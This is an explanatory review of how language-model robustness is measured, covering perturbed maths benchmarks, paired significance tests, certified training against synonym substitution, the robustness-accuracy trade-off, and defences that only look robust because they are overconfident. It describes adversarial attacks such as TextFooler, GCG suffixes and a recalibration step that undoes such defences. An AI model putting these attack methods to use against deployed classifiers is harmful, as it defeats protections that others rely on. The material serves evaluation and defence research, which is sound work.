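For the first three models, scores on the training problems fell when the numbers were changed, while scores on the test problems rose slightly. If the new numbers had made the problems harder, both scores should have fallen, so memorisation is the most likely reason for the drop. For MetaMath, memorisation seems to account for most of the original score on training problems.

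The hard edits lowered the scores of all 18 models. OpenAI's o1-mini fell from 94.3% on the originals to 78.5%, and GPT-4o from 67.0% to 39.4%. Much of the drop is expected because the new problems are harder, but some errors came from applying the old method where it no longer worked. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten were sitting in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. The hard version also requires them to be sitting in a certain order, which makes the answer 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated this as the original problem and answered 1/12.

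Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors per model and attributed eight of o1-mini's (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to this kind of memorisation. These percentages are very uncertain because the samples are so small.

An earlier study shows how easily changing the numbers in a problem can affect its difficulty. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school-level word problems from the GSM8K benchmark into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models, found that most did worse on the new versions, and concluded that language models don't perform genuine logical reasoning.

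The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* soon questioned the statistics, pointing out that a score on 100 questions has a wide margin of error. One published template also draws the total number of toys from 100 to 500, while the original problem had 62. The blog post estimated that the larger numbers in this template would cause Phi-3.5-mini to make enough arithmetic errors to lower its score by 4.5 points, compared with the model's overall drop of 5.9 points.

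In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) later retested 20 of the open models, using a statistical analysis that accounts for the difficulty shared by the 50 versions of each problem. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new versions had larger numbers overall, and after adjusting for this, the change remained significant in only four models. With only 100 original problems, the test could easily have missed smaller drops in the other models.

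### Comparing the drops of two models

Robustness studies are usually meant to find out whether one model is more robust than another, and testing each model's drop for significance separately is not enough for that. In C-BOD, the drop was significant for Llama 3.1 8B and not for Llama 3.2 3B. But the 8B model lost 102 correct answers and the 3B model lost 89, a difference of 13 out of about 14,000 questions, so these results don't show that the 3B model is more robust.

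Comparing two models' robustness requires testing the difference between their drops. Suppose that when 1,000 questions are rephrased, model A loses 80 correct answers and gains 50, while model B loses 70 and gains 50. A's drop of 3.0 points is significant, and B's drop of 2.0 points is not (its McNemar statistic is 3.3). If the errors in the two drops are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(1.14² + 1.09²) = 1.6 points. The difference itself is 1.0 point, so there is no good evidence that A is less robust than B.

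Because both models answered the same questions, a researcher can do better by comparing them question by question. On each question, a model scores +1 if it answered only the original version correctly, −1 if it answered only the rephrased version correctly, and 0 otherwise. The researcher then subtracts B's score from A's. The average of these differences is the difference between the models' drops in accuracy, and the spread of the differences gives the standard error of that average without assuming that the models' results are independent.

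Kodavali and Singh (2026) report results in *LANTERN* that need such a test. They added typos, doubled letters and missing letters to the questions in four multiple-choice benchmarks and tested 12 open models. On MUSR, a test of reasoning about stories, typos in half the words lowered phi-4's accuracy from 50.1% to 40.3% but raised Llama-3.2-1B's from 34.4% to 35.7%.

The paper doesn't report a paired test, but its percentages fit a benchmark of 756 questions, on which phi-4 lost a net 74 correct answers. Even if the typos had changed phi-4's correctness on all 756 questions, McNemar's statistic would be 74² ÷ 756 = 7.2, so the drop is significant. Llama's net gain of 10 correct answers would be significant only if its correctness had changed on 26 questions or fewer, which seems unlikely with so many typos. The gain is probably noise, but the 11-point gap between the two models' changes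 is probably real. If each model's correctness changed on a quarter of the questions, the standard error of that gap would be about 2.5 points.

Smaller differences in *LANTERN* are less reliable. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on the unaltered GPQA questions is 34.4% in one table and 31.9% in another. This 2.5-point gap is as large as many of the changes that Kodavali and Singh attribute to noise in the questions.

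Significance tests can't detect a faulty baseline, either. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 22.2% when a tenth of the words contained typos. Kodavali and Singh describe the model as robust. But 7.4% is below the roughly 10% expected from guessing, and the model scored between 20% and 23% in all nine noisy conditions, however many words had errors. When they altered the answer options and left the questions unchanged, the model scored 8% or less. Typos are very unlikely to have tripled its accuracy. More likely, something in the prompt or the grading differed between the runs with altered questions and the others.

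## Training against word substitutions: robustness gained at the cost of clean accuracy

Most of the models described so far had no special training to resist altered input. Such training can raise a model's accuracy under attack, but it can also lower its accuracy on ordinary text. Either change shrinks the drop from clean accuracy to accuracy under attack, so a smaller drop alone doesn't show that the training worked.

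*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes classifiers trained to resist an attacker who may replace every word in a text with a similar one. The models are small by current standards, but the paper reports enough measurements to separate the training's effect on robustness from its effect on clean accuracy.

### Which substitutions the attacker may use

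Jia and colleagues allow each word up to eight substitutes, which are its nearest neighbours in a table of word embeddings adjusted to keep antonyms apart. They use a language model to rule out substitutes that make the surrounding text much less probable. These rules are a tighter version of those in the older genetic-algorithm attack, whose changes people rated poorly for preserving meaning. The older attack could replace the same word several times, drifting further from the original each time. The new rules allow one replacement per word, always judged against the original text.

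Some of the altered text still reads oddly. In one negative review, "worst" became "toughest" and "bad" became "wicked", though a reader would probably still call the review negative. In another, changing only "found" to "discovered" in a sentence about having finally found a worse movie made a normally trained classifier label the review positive.

A typical film review from the IMDB dataset has about 10³¹ allowed versions, because the attacker can combine substitutions freely. No search can try them all, so a harmful version may exist even if an attack fails to find one.

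### How interval bounds rule out every combination

Jia and colleagues avoided the search with a technique called interval bound propagation. It calculates a range that must contain the model's output for every version of a text, without running the model on each one.

1. Turn each word into a list of numbers, as language models normally do. For each position in the text, look at the original word and all its substitutes, and record the lowest and highest value of each number.
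2. Carry these ranges through the network, layer by layer. Where the network multiplies by a positive weight, the lowest input gives the lowest output. Where the weight is negative, the highest input does.
3. Look at the range for the final score. If all of it lies on the correct side of the decision threshold, no combination of substitutions can change the prediction.

In a toy version, a classifier gives each word one number and calls a text positive if the numbers add up to more than zero. "Best" has the value 0.9 and its substitute "better" has 0.5. "Films" has 0.1 and its substitute "movies" has −0.2. The lowest possible sum is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so "best films" stays positive whichever of these words the attacker chooses. Finding that sum takes only the lowest value at each position, so there is no need to check every combination.

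The ranges can be too wide for the method to certify a prediction that no substitution would change. Suppose one word has the values (1, 0), its only substitute has (0, 1), and the classifier calls a text positive if the two values add up to more than 0.5. Both words give a sum of 1, so the text is positive either way. But the lowest first value and the lowest second value are both 0, so the method computes a lower bound of 0 for the sum and can't certify the text.

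Certified accuracy is the share of items that the method proves correct in every allowed version, so it is a lower bound on the model's true worst-case accuracy. Accuracy under an actual attack is an upper bound, because a better search might find more errors. The guarantee covers only the listed substitutions, so a typo or an added sentence could still change the prediction.

Jia and colleagues also used this calculation in training. They trained their models to minimise a weighted sum of the ordinary training loss (a measure of error) on the original text and an upper bound on the loss for the worst allowed version. For comparison, they trained some models normally and others with data augmentation, which added four randomly altered copies of each training example.

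### What certified training achieved

They tested several simple networks on IMDB reviews and on SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows their convolutional network (CNN), which combines information from neighbouring words, and a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order:

| Model and dataset | Training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
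|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, IMDB | Normal | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| CNN, IMDB | Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| CNN, IMDB | Certified | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Bag-of-words, SNLI | Normal | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| Bag-of-words, SNLI | Data augmentation | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| Bag-of-words, SNLI | Certified | 75.0% | 72.7% |

For the certified CNN, the true worst-case accuracy on the tested reviews lies between 74.2% and 75.0%, so its apparent robustness can't be just the result of a poor search by the attack. For the augmented CNN, the true worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%.

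Augmentation did much better on SNLI than on IMDB. An IMDB review can be hundreds of words long, so a few copies with random substitutions cover almost none of the combinations an attacker could use. SNLI sentences are short, and the attacker could change only one of the two in each example, so there were fewer combinations to cover.

Certified training also made the models less accurate on unaltered text. The CNN's clean accuracy on IMDB was 81%, compared with 89% after normal training. The bag-of-words model's clean accuracy on SNLI was 79%, compared with 83% after normal training.

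Jia and colleagues then varied the weight that the CNN's training gave to the worst-case bound from 1% to 100%, and plotted clean accuracy against accuracy under attack. The more robust versions had lower clean accuracy. The researchers made the same comparison for data augmentation, with 1 to 64 altered copies per review, but no number of copies produced high accuracy under attack.

### Separating lost accuracy from gained robustness

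Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = clean error + share of items answered correctly that an allowed change can flip

Robust error is the share of items that the model gets wrong in at least one allowed version. The second term on the right, which Zhang and colleagues call boundary error, is the absolute drop in accuracy that a perfect attack would cause. A real attack may miss some of the items that a perfect one would flip.

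After robustness training, the flippable share can fall because the model resists more changes or because it gets fewer clean items right. The accuracies show how much each contributes:

fall in flippable share = loss of clean accuracy + gain in accuracy under attack

Applying this to four cases, two of them from studies discussed earlier, gives very different pictures:

| Change in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct but flipped by the attack |
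|---|---|---|---|
| Certified training, CNN on IMDB | 89% → 81% | 7.9% → 75.0% | 81.1% → 6.0% |
| Certified training, bag-of-words on SNLI | 83% → 79% | 40.5% → 75.0% | 42.5% → 4.0% |
| Further training on other tasks, BERT on hate speech | 78.1% → 69.9% | 54.3% → 55.0% | 23.8% → 14.9% |
| Training on TextFooler's examples, attacked with HotFlip | 77.3% → 61.9% | 64.6% → 55.8% | 12.7% → 6.1% |

The flippable share fell in every row. For the certified CNN it fell by about 75 points, 67 from higher accuracy under attack and 8 from lower clean accuracy, so almost all the improvement was real. For BERT on hate speech it fell by 8.9 points, 8.2 of them from lower clean accuracy. In the last row, accuracy under attack went down, so the share fell only because the model got fewer clean items right.

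The attack mostly flipped predictions that the certified CNN had barely got right. Before the attack, the certified CNN had more than 70% confidence in the correct label for only 14% of these reviews. The normally trained CNN had been that confident on 92% of the reviews where the attack flipped its prediction.

### Comparing models at the same clean accuracy

Zhang and colleagues used their decomposition to design a training method called TRADES. It minimises the error on unaltered items plus a penalty for any difference between the model's outputs on the original and altered versions. The penalty doesn't depend on whether either output is correct. If the penalty's weight is high enough, a model that always gives the same answer can minimise the total.

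They varied this weight on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. An attacker could change every pixel slightly:

| Weight of the penalty | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct but flipped by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 64.8% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% | 51.9% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 42.3% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 34.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 31.1% |

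The first increase in the weight is a good trade, since it lowers clean accuracy by less than 2 points and raises accuracy under attack by 11. The last increase lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points and adds only 1.0 under attack. The flippable share still falls by about 3 points in that step, but two-thirds of the fall comes from lost clean accuracy.

A table like this describes a trade-off curve, and a single robust model is one point on it. If method A gives 82% clean accuracy and 50% under attack, and method B gives 88% and 45%, these figures aren't enough to tell which method is better. With a different setting, B might also reach 50% under attack at 82% clean accuracy. A fair comparison requires tuning both methods to the same clean accuracy and then measuring their accuracy under attack.

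One pair of methods compared by Zhang and colleagues nearly meets this standard. With a strong penalty, TRADES scored 84.9% on clean inputs and 56.6% under attack. An older method that also penalised sensitivity to small changes scored 85.3% and 45.9%. Clean accuracy differs by less than half a point, so it can't explain TRADES's 11-point advantage under attack.

Two models don't need to be matched when one is better on both scores. With a weaker penalty, TRADES had 88.6% accuracy on clean input and 49.1% under attack, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for ordinary adversarial training.

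It also helps to compare a new training method with a simple mix of two existing models. Sending half of all IMDB reviews to the normally trained CNN and half to the certified one would give an average accuracy of about 85% on clean text and 41% under attack. A new method that reached 85% and 40% would add nothing to this, despite far exceeding the normally trained CNN's 7.9% under attack.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

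Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed an artificial task in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* on which training a model to be robust lowers its clean accuracy. The general idea is that some features of an input help a model get the right answer but are easy for an attacker to change. Howe, Zajac and colleagues write in *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* that this line of research attributes vulnerability to such "non-robust features".

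Suppose one clue in a text points to the right answer 90% of the time and no allowed edit can affect it. Suppose also that many weaker clues together point to the right answer 99% of the time, but an attacker can reverse them. A model that relies on the weaker clues gets 99% on clean items and almost nothing under attack, while a model that ignores them gets 90% on both. On this task, no training method can produce a model that gets 99% on both.

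Some evidence suggests a similar pattern in real models. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers and found that smaller changes were enough to fool the more accurate ones. According to one of its fitted formulas, the change needed to fool a classifier with 80% accuracy is about a third as large as for one with 60%. The paper suggests this is because telling similar classes apart, such as dog breeds, requires sensitivity to small details. But this trend is across different networks, so it doesn't show what would happen to a single network trained to be robust.

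*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is avoidable. It proves that if the classes are far enough apart, a classifier exists that is both accurate and robust. Suppose any two items from different classes are at least 2r apart, and the attacker can move an item by less than r. An altered item is then still closer to its own class than to any other, so a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class will always be right.

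The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the data. In the example with the clues, an attacker can make an item from one class look just like an item from the other, so the classes aren't far enough apart for the theorem to apply.

Zhang and colleagues construct an artificial example that shows how much depends on this assumption. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into narrow strips that alternate between negative and positive. An attacker can move a number by the width of one strip. A perfect classifier has a clean error of 0% and a robust error of 100%, while one that always answers "positive" has 50% for both. But moving a number into the next strip also changes its correct label, so the perfect classifier's answers count as errors only because they are scored against the original labels. The same problem affects some of the altered texts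 in AdvGLUE.

In language, the distance between classes depends on which edits the rules allow. Jia and colleagues considered grouping all words connected by chains of allowed substitutions and treating each group as a single word. This would have guaranteed robustness, but one group would have contained 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". If an attacker could follow these chains freely, no accurate sentiment classifier could be robust. If the attacker can substitute each word only once, the classes may be far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust.

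The theorem guarantees only that a suitable classifier exists, not that training will find it. Still, some of the accuracy lost in certified training probably comes from the training method. The certified CNN got only 86% of its own training reviews right, less than the normally trained CNN got on unseen reviews. Making the network larger didn't help, but Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might.

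### The measured cost depends on the comparison model

How much clean accuracy does robustness training cost in practice? Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, points out that papers on robust image classifiers usually report the robust model's clean accuracy but not what a normally trained ("vanilla") model would score. He compared 186 robust classifiers with several vanilla references. The table shows the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points:

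| Dataset and permitted change | Compared with the best vanilla model | Compared with the median vanilla model | Compared with the same or a similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small change to every pixel | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, limit on the total change | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, small change to every pixel | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, small change to every pixel | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 |

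On ImageNet, the apparent loss of clean accuracy from robust training is either 18 points or 8.5, depending on the baseline. The baseline also matters for individual models. On CIFAR-10, the TRADES model with 84.9% clean accuracy is 10.4 points behind Zhang and colleagues' normally trained network with the same architecture, and 14.6 points behind the best vanilla model in VanillaBench.

Bunzel concludes that the trade-off is much larger than it usually appears in individual papers. The comparison with the best model supports this conclusion for a company choosing between a robust classifier and the best one available. But it is a poor measure of how much accuracy is lost through adversarial training itself, because the best models trained without it may also have better architectures or more training data.

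The comparison by architecture comes closer to that, but it has problems too. For 94 of the 184 models with a match, Bunzel used a related architecture because he had no vanilla score for the exact one. On CIFAR-100, using only the exact matches reduces the average gap from 17.5 points to 14.0, but leaves just ten models. All the ImageNet matches are exact, but the vanilla scores there come from the original training recipes rather than improved ones, which may make the loss in clean accuracy look smaller than it is.

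For text as well, the measured loss of accuracy depends on the baseline. The certified CNN was 8 points less accurate on IMDB than the same network trained normally. Both were much less accurate than the largest classifier tested in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), a pretrained language model that got at least 96.5% of IMDB reviews right. Replacing that model with the certified CNN to get the guarantee would lower accuracy by roughly 15 points, although the two studies prepared the reviews differently.

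### Adversarial training without a loss of clean accuracy

Howe and colleagues found a much smaller loss of clean accuracy when they trained larger language models to resist attacks. They turned models from two families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5, into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam and judging film reviews. The attacks added a short, usually meaningless string of tokens and left the original text unchanged.

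Robustness was measured by attack success rate, the share of the model's correct answers that became wrong under attack. Items the model already got wrong before the attack were excluded, because errors on them might reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of robustness.

Before any robustness training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On IMDB, the main attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. The two models' clean accuracies were about 86% and 96%, so accuracy under attack rose from nearly zero to over 76%, far more than the difference in clean accuracy could explain. But on spam detection, increasing model size from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made the attack more successful, even though models of all sizes classified nearly all the clean emails correctly.

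In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 training examples and added the results to a pool kept across rounds. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples, a mix of attacked texts from the pool and clean texts. Most of this training used GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to add, and the attack became stronger from round to round.

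On several tasks, attack success fell from over 90% to below 20% after five rounds of training, and to below 5% with more. Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved. If clean accuracy stays at 95%, a fall in attack success from 90% to 20% raises accuracy under attack from 9.5% to 76%, and the whole gain comes from resisting more attacks rather than from a change in clean accuracy.

"Stayed the same" is approximate, because the clean test had 500 items, which gives a margin of error of about 2 points at 95% accuracy. A small loss could have gone undetected. Clean accuracy may also have risen partly because each round included more training on clean examples. Even so, a loss as large as the CNN's 8 points should have been visible.

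The type of attack probably explains much of the difference from certified training. Synonym substitution changes the words that carry a review's meaning, so a model that resists it may have to ignore some useful distinctions. Nonsense added to the end of a review carries no information, so a model can learn to ignore it without getting worse at reading the rest.

Tests with the added tokens in other places support this explanation. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models to detect spam with the tokens at the end of the text. When the tokens came 90% of the way through instead, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model reliably resisted the attack. The training seems to have taught the models to handle odd text near the end more than odd text in general.

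### Ignoring changes that matter

A model that learns to ignore the end of a text could also ignore something important there. If a glowing review ends with "Just kidding, I hated every minute", the correct label is negative. Howe and colleagues didn't test for this, because all their attacks were meant to leave the correct label unchanged.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, distinguish two errors that a small edit can cause. A model is fickle if it changes its answer when the correct answer stays the same, which is the failure robustness tests usually measure. It is obstinate if it keeps its answer when the correct answer changes.

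Suppose a model has to say whether two questions mean the same thing, and it correctly answers yes for "How can I lower my blood pressure?" and "How do I reduce my blood pressure?" If an edit changes "reduce" to "raise" and the model still answers yes, the model is obstinate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a similar mistake in MATH-Perturb when it gave the original problem's answer to the edited probability problem.

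Chen and colleagues found that standard adversarial training, which targets fickleness, may make models more obstinate in paraphrase detection and in judging whether one sentence follows from another. In both tasks a single word can decide the answer, so training a model to treat similar words alike is risky. Mislabeled training examples could make this worse. If a model trains on the AdvGLUE item that replaced "influenced" with "infected" but kept the original answer, it learns to overlook the difference in meaning.

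The decomposition of robust error can't reveal this problem, because it only counts failures on edits that are supposed to leave the answer unchanged.

Chen and colleagues propose training against both failures at once with contrastive learning, which teaches a model to represent some pairs of texts as similar and others as different. Testing for both failures requires two edited versions of each item, one that preserves the answer and one that changes it. The SNLI results for certified training cover only the first kind of edit. They show that the bag-of-words model usually kept its correct answer when an attacker swapped in similar words, but not how often it would change its answer when a swap made that answer wrong.

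## Overconfident classifiers: robustness that disappears under a better attack

A defence can raise accuracy under attack and leave clean accuracy unchanged without making the model more robust. The attack's search may work less well against the defended model, so that it misses wordings that still cause errors.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, made a classifier look three times as robust by changing only its confidence, without changing any of its predictions on clean text.

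### Confidence and temperature

A classifier first gives each class a raw score, known as a logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of class c = exp(score of c ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(score ÷ T) over all classes

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Dividing every score by the same T doesn't change which score is highest, so temperature affects the confidence but not the prediction. A temperature well below 1 pushes confidence towards 100%. A very high temperature pushes the probabilities towards an equal split, so confidence approaches 50% with two classes.

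A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. The main classifier in the study, DeBERTa, averaged 97.1% confidence and 89.0% accuracy on film reviews, so it was somewhat overconfident to begin with.

Attacks such as TextFooler depend on small changes in confidence, both to decide which words to replace and to choose among synonyms. Suppose a model correctly classifies a review as negative, and the attack deletes one word at a time to see which matter most. These are invented scores:

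| Text | Lead of "negative" over "positive" | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 3.0 | 95.3% | over 99.9999999% |
| Without "dull" | 1.0 | 73.1% | 99.9999998% |
| Without "film" | 2.8 | 94.3% | over 99.9999999% |

At the normal temperature, deleting "dull" lowers confidence by 22 points and deleting "film" lowers it by 1, so the attack starts with "dull". At T = 0.05, all three confidences are so close to 1 that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic would round them to exactly 1, and every word then seems equally unimportant. The attack has the same problem when it compares synonyms. It can detect a synonym that flips the prediction, but it can't rank the others by how close they came, so it can make progress toward flipping the prediction over several words only by luck.

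Raina and colleagues compared how TextFooler ranked words for a normal model and for an extremely overconfident copy of it. The average rank correlation was only 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order. They attribute this to a noisy signal. Rounding probably causes much of the difference, since with two classes and exact arithmetic, changing the temperature would not change TextFooler's ranking.

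### The same predictions with three times the accuracy under attack

Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short film reviews, and then lowered the model's temperature. Its clean accuracy stayed at 88.96%, but its accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 17.82% to 54.35%.

Switching to the attack success rate would not have revealed the problem, because that score fell from 80% to 39%. Splitting the improvement into lost clean accuracy and gained accuracy under attack would not have revealed it either. Clean accuracy didn't change, so all 36.5 points would have counted as a real gain.

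An attacker can undo the effect in three steps:

1. Take some reviews with known labels and find the temperature that gives the correct labels the highest overall probability. For the overconfident DeBERTa, this brought average confidence down from 99.98% to about 90%.
2. Run the attack on a copy of the model that uses this temperature.
3. Submit the altered texts to the original model.

The last step works because the copy and the original always make the same predictions, so any text that fools one also fools the other. After recalibration, accuracy under TextFooler was 17.82% again.

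The size of the false gain depended on the attack. Lowering the temperature raised accuracy under PWWS, another word-substitution attack, from 20.4% to 59.3%, and under DeepWordBug, a typo attack, from 20.1% to 65.6%. Accuracy under BAE rose only from 31.4% to 37.7%, possibly because BAE often swaps in antonyms, which can flip a prediction without the attack having to follow small changes in confidence.

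The increase also varied between datasets. On AG News, which has four classes of news article, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.6% to 84.8%, close to the clean accuracy of 93.8%. On tweets labeled with six emotions, it rose only from 5.8% to 16.6%. On the film reviews, BERT and RoBERTa behaved much like DeBERTa.

Extreme underconfidence had a smaller effect. Raising the temperature until DeBERTa's average confidence was 50.00007% increased accuracy under TextFooler by only 3 points, to 21.0%. Rounding may also explain this, because 32-bit numbers have about a dozen distinct values between 50% and 50.00007%, so changes in confidence could still guide the attack.

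### Defences that cause overconfidence by accident

Some training methods have the same effect as deliberately lowering a model's temperature. Raina and colleagues noticed this effect in ddi-at, a form of adversarial training developed for images. They adapted it to text by altering the numbers that represent each word instead of the words themselves.

The cause was gradient normalisation, a detail of the method that rescales every training update to the same size. Updates normally shrink as the model's errors shrink, so keeping them the same size probably makes training push the scores apart long after the model has got most examples right. The average confidence of ddi-at on clean reviews was 99.97% with gradient normalisation and 96.98% without it.

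Raina and colleagues then added the same step to ordinary training and to PGD, an older form of adversarial training:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.96% | 17.82% | 17.80% |
| Ordinary, with gradient normalisation | 88.56% | 47.22% | 18.79% |
| ddi-at | 87.90% | 56.54% | 18.36% |
| PGD | 88.24% | 19.92% | 19.90% |
| PGD, with gradient normalisation | 88.59% | 58.02% | 17.73% |

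The model in the second row was trained without adversarial examples, yet it appeared far more robust than the one trained with ordinary PGD. After recalibration, about half a point of ddi-at's apparent 39-point gain remained, well within the variation between training runs.

Recalibration barely changed the scores for ordinary PGD or for a model trained on DeepWordBug's altered texts. That model had 37.4% accuracy under DeepWordBug both before and after recalibration, compared with about 20% for ordinary training, so its gain against that attack didn't come from miscalibration.

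False robustness can also lead a developer to choose the wrong version of a method. When ddi-at used three search steps to find each adversarial example, its accuracy under PWWS was 61.1% before recalibration and 23.1% after. With seven steps, it was 40.1% before and 31.2% after. A developer who tuned the method using the scores from before recalibration would have chosen the three-step version, which is less robust.

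### A gain that survives recalibration

Raina and colleagues also raised the temperature during training. At T = 200, the model needs much larger differences between its scores to reach the same training loss. They suggest that an attack must then change the scores more to flip a prediction.

That can't be the whole explanation, because lowering a trained model's temperature also enlarges the differences between its scores but doesn't make it more robust. Robustness depends on how large those differences are compared with how much replacing a word changes the scores. High-temperature training may improve this ratio, but Raina and colleagues leave a rigorous explanation to future work.

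On Rotten Tomatoes, the model trained at T = 200 had 56.62% accuracy under TextFooler when used at the normal temperature, but 26.83% after recalibration. A model trained at T = 1 had 18.79%. Recalibration therefore reduced the apparent gain from about 38 points to about 8.

Clean accuracy fell from 88.56% to 87.55%. The share of reviews that the model got right but the attack could flip fell by 9 points, of which 1 came from lower clean accuracy and 8 from higher accuracy under attack. Most of this gain seems to be real, unlike the gain from ddi-at. Its size is uncertain because it averages three training runs that varied a lot (a standard deviation of 4.6 points), but accuracy also rose by 3 to 14 points under the other three attacks.

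High-temperature training helped less elsewhere. They tested it on six datasets in all. On the emotion tweets, a temperature of 20 made no difference to accuracy under TextFooler, while a temperature of 200 raised it from 6.5% to 11.8% but lowered clean accuracy by 7 points. On AG News, a temperature of 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%, although it helped when they trained on about a tenth of the data.

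They report that a high temperature also improves several kinds of adversarial training. However, for three of the four methods, the scores listed for training with and without gradient normalisation are identical, including the standard deviations. This is probably a copying error, so those comparisons are less reliable.

### How to check whether an attack has failed

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy and, unlike a certified bound, depends on how well the attack searches. For the overconfident DeBERTa, this upper bound was 54.35%, and recalibration lowered it to 17.82%.

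Raina and colleagues recommend recalibrating the model in every robustness evaluation. This is quick because it only requires fitting a single number on clean text, but it can fail. For the underconfident DeBERTa, recalibration left average confidence at about 50%, and accuracy under DeepWordBug fell only from 32.2% to 31.5%. A slower method, which searches for the temperature at which the attack lowers accuracy most, reduced accuracy to 22.0%. An evaluator should therefore check that confidence is in a normal range after recalibration before trusting the result.

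Another check is to take altered texts that fooled a different model and try them on the defended one:

| Defended model | TextFooler run directly | Texts that TextFooler found for another model | TextFooler after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ddi-at | 56.5% | 52.5% | 18.4% |
| Trained at T = 200 | 56.6% | 46.9% | 26.8% |

An attack aimed at a model should normally lower its accuracy more than texts borrowed from an attack on another model. In both rows the borrowed texts lowered it more, which suggests that the direct attack wasn't working properly. But accuracy on the borrowed texts was still far higher than accuracy under attack after recalibration. A transfer test can therefore expose a false gain in robustness, but passing one is weak evidence that a gain is real.

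Running several kinds of attack also helps. BAE was the weakest of the four attacks against the normal DeBERTa and the strongest against the overconfident one, which suggests that the other attacks had lost their signal. Comparing against an attack that ignores confidence is even better. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) describes earlier attacks that use only the predicted label. They first change a text so heavily that the model misclassifies it, then undo as many changes as possible while the prediction stays wrong. Overconfidence can't disrupt these attacks, though they often need many queries.

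The evaluator can also give the attack a larger budget, meaning more queries or looser limits on what it may change. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes an extreme version from image research, in which the attacker may change anything. Such an attack should nearly always succeed, because the attacker can swap in a different picture. With film reviews, the attacker could replace a negative review with a positive one. If the prediction doesn't change, either it doesn't depend on the input or the test is faulty.

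A defence that works by hiding information protects a model only until attackers change their method. It might stop an attacker who runs TextFooler with its default settings. But anyone who can see the model's raw scores can recalibrate them, and an attacker who sees only the predicted label never relied on confidence.

### A reported attack success rate of zero

*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) reports results that need these checks. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 48% to 3%, while RoBERTa and Google's Flan-T5 each had an attack success rate of 0%. The paper concludes that some language models have developed effective defensive mechanisms.

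The first problem is the small number of texts. BERT classified 48 of 100 texts correctly, and the TextFooler attack changed its answer on 45 of those 48. The test of RoBERTa used only 20 texts and a different attack, BERTAttack. RoBERTa classified 7 of them correctly, and the attack failed on all 7. An attack with a true success rate of one in three would still fail on all 7 about 6% of the time.

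(A summary table gives RoBERTa's clean accuracy as 20%, not 35%. The average of 239.71 queries per attack comes to a whole number of queries for seven attacks but not for four, so 35% is probably correct.)

BERTAttack also ran against BERT and succeeded on all 7 texts it attacked. If the two tests used comparable texts, the difference between 7 out of 7 and 0 out of 7 is very unlikely to be chance, even with so few texts.

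The more serious problem is BERT's low clean accuracy. Gidatkar and colleagues tested it on SST-2, a film-review task with two classes, so its 48% is about what guessing would achieve. The BERT that Raina and colleagues trained on film reviews got 85% right. Gidatkar and colleagues describe no training on the task, and without it BERT's predictions would be more or less arbitrary. An attack that flips 94% of them shows little about how robust BERT is when it can do the task.

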